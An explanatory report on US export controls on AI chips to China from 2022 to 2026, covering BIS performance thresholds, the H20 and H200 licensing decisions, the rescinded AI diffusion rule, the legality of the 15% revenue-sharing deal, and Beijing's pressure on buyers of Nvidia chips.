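# The 2025 loosening of US AI chip export controls and the US–China AI race

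## What do the US chip controls restrict, and why does computing power matter?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before shipping high-end processors to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It said it was worried, largely for military reasons, that China could use advanced chips to train AI models that could help it design weapons and run surveillance.

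In 2025 the Trump administration loosened parts of this system. It stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule from the last days of the Biden administration. It licensed the US company Nvidia to sell China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December it announced it would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. How much these decisions mattered depends a good deal on what Chinese firms could buy before and what each chip is good at.

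### Training, inference and research

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and a leading model needs far more of this computation than one chip can do in a useful time, so developers wire tens of thousands of chips together. In June 2025 Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank that is critical of the sales.

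Inference uses more computing power per query when a model reasons at length before answering or works through a long task as an agent. Research also requires computing power, because developers have to test new designs and training methods on real hardware, and a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. IFP adds that as AI systems take on more of the research, a country's stock of inference chips becomes part of its research capacity.

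Chips work in clusters, so a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more money, electricity and engineering work. A limit on each chip's speed therefore restrains a developer only through these added demands, unless the number of chips is limited too.

Chips also differ in arithmetic speed and in memory bandwidth, the maximum rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processing units. In training, a chip handles thousands of pieces of text at once and does many calculations with each number it fetches, so arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. In inference, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that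 bandwidth matters most when inputs or outputs are long.

### Why US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both the Hopper generation, which includes the H20, H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell generation. A Hopper chip could travel from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States.

BIS controls chips made abroad through its foreign direct product rule, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini described in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The rule applies to chips that meet the performance thresholds and are bound for China, if they are the direct product of specified US software or technology or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Since almost every advanced chip factory depends on American design software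 and machines, the rule covers nearly all high-end chips, including those that a Chinese firm designs and orders from a foreign factory.

In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery, to stop them from building data centres abroad with chips they could not import. BIS restated the requirement in May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The requirement did not cover Chinese firms that rented computing power from foreign owners, because they took no delivery of chips. BIS did not issue a rule aimed at such remote access until November 2026.

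### How BIS sets the thresholds

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on versions of its leading chips, and could sell these versions, the A800 and H800, to China without a licence. BIS rewrote the test in October 2023 because it had concluded that chips under its limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, according to Export Compliance Daily.

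The new version dropped the connection speed and kept arithmetic, under the name total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, the score is therefore the speed on the chip's data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits that store each number. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their scores at the two lengths are about the same. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

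The H20, for example, has a peak speed of 148 trillion operations, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is therefore 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368.

That number sits just under a line. Under the 2023 rule, a chip for data centres needs a licence if its total processing performance is

- 4,800 or more, whatever its size;
- 2,400 to 4,800, with a performance density of at least 1.6;
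- 1,600 to 2,400, with a performance density of at least 3.2.

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. The H20 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of roughly 2.9. It falls 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and below the density threshold by a slightly wider margin, as one would expect of a chip that Nvidia designed to avoid the restrictions.

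None of these thresholds measures memory bandwidth. Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic to the legal limit and leave its memory fast.

### Licences

Companies can export chips above the thresholds only with a licence. BIS decides together with other agencies whether to grant one. If the policy is a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. If it is case-by-case review, they judge each application against stated conditions, with no presumption of refusal. From 2022 BIS applied the presumption of denial to Chinese buyers, and case-by-case review to companies in China with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries.

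In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for export to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. Faster chips remain under the presumption of denial. The United States raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

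BIS can still refuse any application, but the change affects which companies apply. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies seldom apply for a licence they expect the government to deny.

### Five chips compared

The Nvidia figures below are rounded from the company's published specifications. The speed and bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C are calculated from IFP's estimates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. A stock of chips in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed, measured here at 16-bit precision.

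| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Status under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | Licence needed for China since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
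| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2,500 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 12,000 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | Made for the Chinese market; BIS warns that using it may break US rules |

The B300's total processing performance is high for its 16-bit speed because the legal measure uses a chip's best score across number formats, and the B300 scores best with 4-bit numbers, which it processes at three times its 8-bit rate. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company that used this extra speed to train large models.

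The H20 is a poor chip for training. A job that takes a cluster of H100s one month would take the same number of H20s more than six, even if everything else went equally well. For inference, the H20 can be faster. If a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, the chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory for every token it generates. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and can generate at most 48. This is the most favourable case for the H20, because a busy service uses each parameter it reads to answer many users at once, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. Still, the H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 for training but may be worth several times that for inference, and a total in H100-equivalents doesn't show this difference.

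Such totals also overstate the Ascend's performance. The 910C's specifications give it about three-quarters of an H100's speed, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put its actual performance at 60% of an H100's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. IFP blames unreliable software, which causes more problems in larger clusters. The 910C was Huawei's best chip when Washington made its decisions in 2025. Huawei has since developed a 950 series, but IFP infers from the company's plans that it will not match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

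The step from the H20 to the H200 made the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally import more than six times as fast at arithmetic, but raised its memory bandwidth by only a fifth.

### Main decisions, January 2025 to November 2026

- 15 January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.
- 9 April 2025: the administration put new controls on the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, according to The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*.
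- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it meanwhile, and warned against using Ascend chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
- July 2025: the administration told Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- August 2025: the government announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from those sales, Becher adds.
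- November 2025: BIS suspended for one year a rule that had extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted firms, in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with a 25% fee, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review.
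- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that firms with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they are located.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricted Chinese remote access to chips in data centres worldwide and formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

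## What did the May 2025 rescission of the AI diffusion rule remove?

The rescission halted a worldwide licensing system two days before exporters had to comply. The system would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, and it included the first US export controls on AI models. The older controls on China stayed in force.

Those older controls already covered more than 40 countries, including Russia, Vietnam and the Gulf states, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Buyers elsewhere generally needed no licence. BIS wanted the largest clusters to be in countries with a low risk of diversion or misuse, and wanted companies to store the most advanced US models abroad only under strict security. In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence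 Diffusion* (2025), which extended the licence requirement for the most powerful class of AI chips, including the H100, to every country.

### Three tiers and a cap

An application's chances depended on where the chips were going and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. BIS sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Allies.** Eighteen countries could import chips with almost no restriction: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the European Union's 27 members.
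- **Countries under a US arms embargo.** The law firm Steptoe counts 25, including China and Russia. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.
- **Everyone else.** BIS would presume approval until a country reached a national cap, and would then refuse.

Poland, a NATO member, fell into the middle tier, along with India, Israel and Singapore. In the text of the rule, BIS (2025) set the cap for each such country at 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so Poland could have imported

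790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

over the three years. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. If Poland's government gave Washington security assurances, BIS could double the figure to 100,000, half the number of Hopper chips that xAI's Colossus held in June 2025.

Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. A B300 scores 60,000, so the same cap would have allowed about 13,000 of them. At 16-bit precision, those 13,000 chips have the computing speed of 33,000 H100s, a third fewer than the number of H100s the cap would have allowed.

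### Small orders and trusted operators

Much of the trade would have been exempt from the cap. A buyer outside the embargoed tier could import 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's estimate, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

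Data-centre operators could also apply for one of two kinds of trusted status. Universal status let companies from allied countries build anywhere outside the embargoed tier with a single approval. National status was also open to companies from the middle tier, but they needed a separate approval for each country and an arrangement between their government and the US government. Chips sent to either kind of operator did not count against the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

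| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer | 26.9 million units a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences, whole country | 790 million units, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | 1,580 million units, 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| National operator, per company and country | 633 million units in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
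| Universal operator | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country, 25% in all countries outside the allied tier | Depends on the company |

US companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

Poland could have hosted more than 50,000 chips, since a single national operator could have held six times as many by 2027. The cap mainly pushed anyone planning a large data centre in the middle tier to seek trusted status and accept its conditions. Operators had to meet US government security standards, have no ties to the Chinese military, stop relying on Chinese AI chips and report to BIS twice a year on the chips in each facility. BIS set the national operators' allowances about one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

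### The control on model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 50,000 H100s working at 40% of peak speed would perform that many operations in about two months.

BIS would presume denial of license applications to export controlled model weights to any recipient headquartered outside the allied tier. Companies from allied countries could keep these weights in middle-tier countries if the facility was secure enough. Trusted operators could sell access to the models in those countries but needed permission to train a controlled model there. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US rules.

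The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model that took less computation to train than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone, in China or elsewhere, released a strong enough open-weight model.

### What had taken effect by May 2025

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with nearly all of it, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security terms for trusted operators. Companies could use only the permissive parts, such as the new licence exceptions, immediately. When BIS announced the rescission on 13 May, no exporter had yet needed a licence to send an H100 to Poland, and the caps had not blocked any shipments.

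Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* advised clients that the earlier rules still applied, including the presumption of denial for China and for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Exporters still needed a licence for the other countries on the older list, but BIS generally presumed approval for those.

### BIS's reasons and its new guidance

BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The announcement contained no estimate of lost sales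 or compliance costs, so the claim about innovation is hard to assess.

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. The most far-reaching, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerns Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. US law forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to US export rules if they know somebody broke those rules in making or shipping it. BIS reasoned that any Chinese chip above its thresholds probably depended on US software or equipment, and that its makers had probably needed licences they did not have. By publishing this conclusion, BIS put companies worldwide on notice that using the chips could bring fines or prison. It exempted buyers who only wanted to test a chip's capabilities.

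Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported a blunter position, that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS issued an updated press release within days. The later version warns only of "risks".

In a policy statement, BIS said that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use US chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS added that it might blacklist foreign firms that trained such models, even if they had broken no rule. Ordinary commercial training did not meet the condition about military intelligence or weapons. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argued that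 once the rescission was official, no US export control would restrict the renting of computing power for AI development in China. The diffusion rule would have closed part of this gap, because it barred many recipients of chips from training controlled models for customers outside the allied tier.

The third document listed warning signs that a buyer might pass chips on to China. They included a customer who had bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, a delivery address in a residential area, and a company website whose English version differed from those in other languages. Exporters who ignored such signs would face harsher treatment if BIS later found a violation.

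### Defenders and critics

Steptoe notes that several prominent US AI companies criticised the rule in public while others supported it. Nvidia opposed it, and European Union officials feared it would limit the EU's access to chips.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises the critics' commercial argument that capped countries would turn to other suppliers, who would use the sales to catch up with US industry. The strength of this argument depends on how soon anyone else could supply comparable chips. The caps ran to the end of 2027, and IFP doesn't expect Huawei to match even the H200 until around then at the earliest, so few buyers of large training clusters could have switched in time. But a government planning its data centres for the 2030s might still have looked for a supplier whose chips Washington could not ration.

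The diplomatic complaint was stronger. The rule's list of allies left out most EU members, so a Polish company that wanted a large cluster faced a cap that a German company did not, even though BIS's main concern was China.

BIS defended the rule by citing US intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. If so, the location of the largest clusters matters even when the owner is friendly, since chips can be resold and model weights can be stolen. BIS also argued that three years of published limits gave industry predictability. MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the framework "an important step forward".

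Both sides were arguing from predictions, because the rule ended before anyone could observe its effect on sales or smuggling.

### The Gulf agreements

The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, where the two governments announced a partnership to build an AI campus with five gigawatts of power. Morrison Foerster cites reports that the partnership would involve exporting hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

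Chip exports to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had required licences since October 2023 and still did after the rescission. But Washington no longer had a published cap to observe, so it could settle quantities and conditions with each government separately. In May 2025, Kirkland & Ellis and Steptoe both reported speculation that access to chips would be negotiated bilaterally, and the UAE partnership fits that description.

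The diffusion rule might still have allowed the campus. An Emirati company with national status could have held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, and American operators could have added their own. But the company would have had to give up Chinese AI chips, and both it and the American operators would have needed permission to train the most advanced closed models there. A negotiated agreement can impose equally strict terms, but it gives Congress and other governments no common standard for judging them.

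### Eighteen months without a formal rescission

BIS had promised to formalise the rescission with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and then to issue a replacement rule. It did neither in 2025, though BIS (2025) listed the rule on its regulatory agenda under the heading "Rescinding". In July 2025, the White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* set up a programme to promote sales of complete AI packages abroad, but it did not create a new licensing system.

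Exporters faced a rule that was still in the regulations but that BIS had promised not to enforce. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, told a government advisory committee in June 2025, "Either fix it or don't," according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Laird would have advised companies to follow the rules as published.

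The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar legal conclusion in May 2026, after a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren. It decided that a blanket order not to enforce a rule was itself a rule, so the Commerce Department should have submitted the order to Congress. The diffusion rule therefore remained in effect, and Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to pursue violations.

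The diffusion rule had also folded the paragraph requiring licences for sales of the strongest chips to Chinese-owned companies into its worldwide requirement. If BIS enforced none of the new text, a literal reader could conclude that the older restriction had gone too. An anonymous memo making this case circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), and two days later BIS stated that the restriction had applied continuously since November 2023. Kirkland & Ellis had read the law the same way as BIS a year earlier, so BIS did not invent this interpretation under pressure. Still, Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed over whether there had been a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

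BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese remote access to chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier country-based licence requirements and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for US-owned buyers. It kept the diffusion rule's exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, but deleted the control on model weights, which it had never enforced.

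## Why did China take so few H20 chips after the US licensed them?

Nvidia sold about $60 million worth of H20 chips under the licences that Washington began granting in August 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the ten weeks before the US government blocked the chip that April. Beijing probably caused most of the difference. Through the summer and autumn of 2025, Chinese regulators pressed companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips. Their motives are harder to establish, because they gave most of these instructions in private and journalists learned of them from unnamed sources.

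### The April licence requirement

While exporters were still preparing for the diffusion rule, the Trump administration closed Chinese firms' main legal route to Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia had needed no licence to sell the H20 because the chip scored just below the US thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed one, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer, according to a Nvidia filing reproduced by TipRanks.

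The requirement also covered memory, which the thresholds had left out. According to a later Nvidia quarterly filing, it applied to the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of communication with other chips, or a combination of the two. Chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by cutting only arithmetic speed.

Nvidia had built up stock for Chinese customers and committed to buying more parts. It warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter to 27 April. The company also had $2.5 billion of H20s it could not ship, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings.

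### The July reversal and the 15% deal

On 15 July, Nvidia announced that it was reapplying for H20 licences and that the US government had assured it of approval. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. American manufacturers depend on China for these magnets, so access to the H20 had become something Washington could trade for them.

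The Commerce Department began issuing the licences more than three weeks later, on 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, according to *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). An unnamed source told Lowenkron and Sasso that Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, would give the same share of its revenue from a comparable chip, the MI308.

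Trump confirmed the Nvidia part at a news conference on 11 August. He said that when Huang asked for the release of the H20, he asked for 20% in return, and Huang bargained him down to 15% (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*).

Trump also called the H20 obsolete and said China already had an equivalent. He was partly right, because Huawei's Ascend 910C does arithmetic about five times as fast as the H20, but it has slower memory and less reliable software.

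Critics disliked the principle of the deal more than the percentage. *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) quotes Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that the United States should not have sold the H20 at all if it endangered national security, and had no reason to penalise the sale if it did not. Defending the deal on the grounds that the money made up for a small risk would require an estimate of that risk, and Trump described the price as the outcome of haggling.

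Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, called the arrangement a "beta test" for other industries (Brady, 2025). This made the legal argument that followed more important, because the arrangement could spread beyond chips.

### Was the deal legal?

The clearest obstacle was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS grants licences. The act forbids any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, as former officials told Export Compliance Daily.

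The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Supreme Court reads this clause to cover any tax that directly burdens exports. The Court allows user fees, which pay for a service the government provides to the exporter, but a charge doesn't qualify just because it is called a user fee. In 1998 the Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving US ports that Congress had called a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China*.

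Courts distinguish a fee from a tax by asking whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matches the service. The H20 payment resembles a tax on both counts, because it was a fixed share of the sales value and BIS does no more work on an application when the chips are expensive. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, gave Fortune the example of a docking fee at a government-run port as a real user fee, and said he could not see how anyone would describe the chip payments that way.

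Another objection is that only Congress can levy taxes. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a payment meant to raise money for the Treasury is a tax, whatever the president calls it, and that Congress never authorised this one. Dong works for a legal advocacy group and wants somebody to sue, so the article argues one side, but it also gives the best replies the government could make.

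The administration said little. In mid-August the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, Fortune reported, and the administration had tried to describe the payment as something other than a tax, according to Gulf Today (2025). Its best constitutional argument is that the H20 can go straight from Taiwan to China, so perhaps nobody exports it "from any State". Dong concedes that some cases support this narrow reading and that the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on it.

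The ban on licence fees applies wherever the chips are shipped from, but the government could argue that it never attached the payment to the licences. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not list the 15% as a condition. But Trump had described the payment very nearly as a condition when he recounted telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". A court that took the president at his word would have trouble treating the payment as voluntary. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, said that the arrangement looked plainly unconstitutional but might still pass legal scrutiny on technical grounds.

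Bringing a case would also be difficult. Nvidia and AMD had accepted the deal, and Gulf Today expected that other companies would have to wait until they could show concrete damage. The 2018 act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a plaintiff would have to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific prohibition. Dong thinks the fee ban is clear enough and that many companies could sue, because if the government granted the licences in return for the payment, anyone the licences hurt can trace the harm to the payment. For example, a US cloud company could have lost Chinese customers to the H20, or an American buyer could have waited longer for chips. The theory is reasonable, but Nvidia sold so few H20s that such a plaintiff would have little harm to show.

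When the administration extended the revenue-sharing idea to the H200, it collected the charge as an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*. The change suggests that officials saw a weakness in simply taking a share of revenue.

### Did anyone pay?

Nvidia probably paid none of the 15% of its China sales that the US planned to take. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told Bloomberg in late August 2025 that the company already had licences and did not have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia still said that US officials expected the payment but had not put it into a regulation.

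Even full payment of the 15% share would have come to only $9 million on $60 million in sales. When the deal became public, HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* cited an estimate that implied a payment of $3.45 billion.

AMD was more compliant. In December 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped its licensed chips, according to Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025). AMD reported in its annual results that it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. If it paid the full share on those sales, the US government received about $58 million.

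### Beijing's campaign against Nvidia's chips

Washington had now licensed the H20, but Chinese regulators were already raising objections to it. The main steps were these:

| Date in 2025 | Agency | Step | How the step became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Cyberspace Administration of China | Summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 | Public notice |
| August | Several regulators, including the Cyberspace Administration | Urged companies to avoid or stop buying the H20 | Press reports, unnamed sources |
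| 15 September | State Administration for Market Regulation | Found, provisionally, that Nvidia had broken antitrust commitments | Public notice |
| Mid-September | Cyberspace Administration | Told large technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Press report, unnamed sources |
| September and October | Customs | Stepped up checks on chip shipments at major ports | Press report, unnamed sources |
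| Reported 5 November | Regulators whom the report did not identify | Barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres | Press report, unnamed sources |

China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and data security, said on its website that it had questioned Nvidia about whether someone could track H20s and switch them off remotely. Members of the US Congress had proposed making chipmakers add roughly similar features to catch smugglers. Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors (hidden features that give outsiders access to a device) and that nobody could control them remotely. It later told investors that the Chinese government's public questions had discouraged customers from buying.

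Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported in August that officials were then privately pressing Chinese companies to stop buying H20s, especially companies with government ties (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). Besides the Cyberspace Administration, the Financial Times named the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. At this stage the regulators were apparently discouraging purchases and had not issued a general ban.

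In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. On 15 September 2025, China's market regulator issued a preliminary antitrust finding that Nvidia had discriminated against those customers by selling them degraded chips, as US export controls required. The finding did not forbid anyone to buy an H20, but it gave Beijing a way to punish Nvidia for following American law.

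Within days the campaign extended to a chip that needed no US licence, the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics processor that Nvidia had adapted for China, with slower memory than the H20. The Financial Times reported on 17 September that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. The newspaper's sources said several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Reuters had reported a day earlier that some large firms thought the chip was poor value, so Nvidia may have lost fewer sales to the order than those plans imply. Asked in London on 17 September about China's regulations, Huang said "I'm disappointed with what I see", according to The Express Tribune.

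In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports. They first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure companies were following the guidance, then widened the checks to more advanced chips smuggled in violation of US rules. The inspections made the guidance much harder to ignore, because companies could no longer be confident of receiving the chips they ordered.

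Reuters reported on 5 November that Chinese guidance required state-funded data centre projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied across the country. As reported, it did not cover private companies building with their own money.

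Only the summons and the antitrust finding are on the official record. Reports of the other steps rely on unnamed sources, who may have had reasons to exaggerate how firm the pressure was. Still, several news organisations described the same pattern over three months, and Nvidia's accounts fit it.

### What Nvidia's accounts show

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its quarters do not match the calendar.

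| Quarter ending | H20 revenue | Licensing position |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | No licence needed until 9 April |
| 27 July 2025 | None from China; about $650 million from a customer elsewhere | Licence needed, none yet granted |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | First licences granted in August |
| 25 January 2026 | About $10 million | Licences in force |

The last figure is the total of about $60 million in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from Nvidia's annual report, minus the $50 million that TrendForce reports for the October quarter. Both numbers are rounded.

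Nvidia sold an average of about $63 million of H20s a day in the 73 days from the start of its first quarter on 27 January until 9 April. Its entire revenue under the licences, from 8 August to 25 January, was roughly one day's sales at that rate. The earlier rate may have been unusually high, because Chinese buyers had good reason to stock up before Washington tightened the rules. But even a tenth of it would have brought in more than $1 billion over the same period.

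Forecasts were equally inaccurate. According to an estimate in HotHardware, without the ban Nvidia would have sold China about 1.5 million H20s for around $23 billion, or about $15,000 a chip. At that price, the licensed sales amounted to about 4,000 chips, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 600 H100s. Sales before the ban amounted to 300,000 chips, equivalent to 45,000 H100s.

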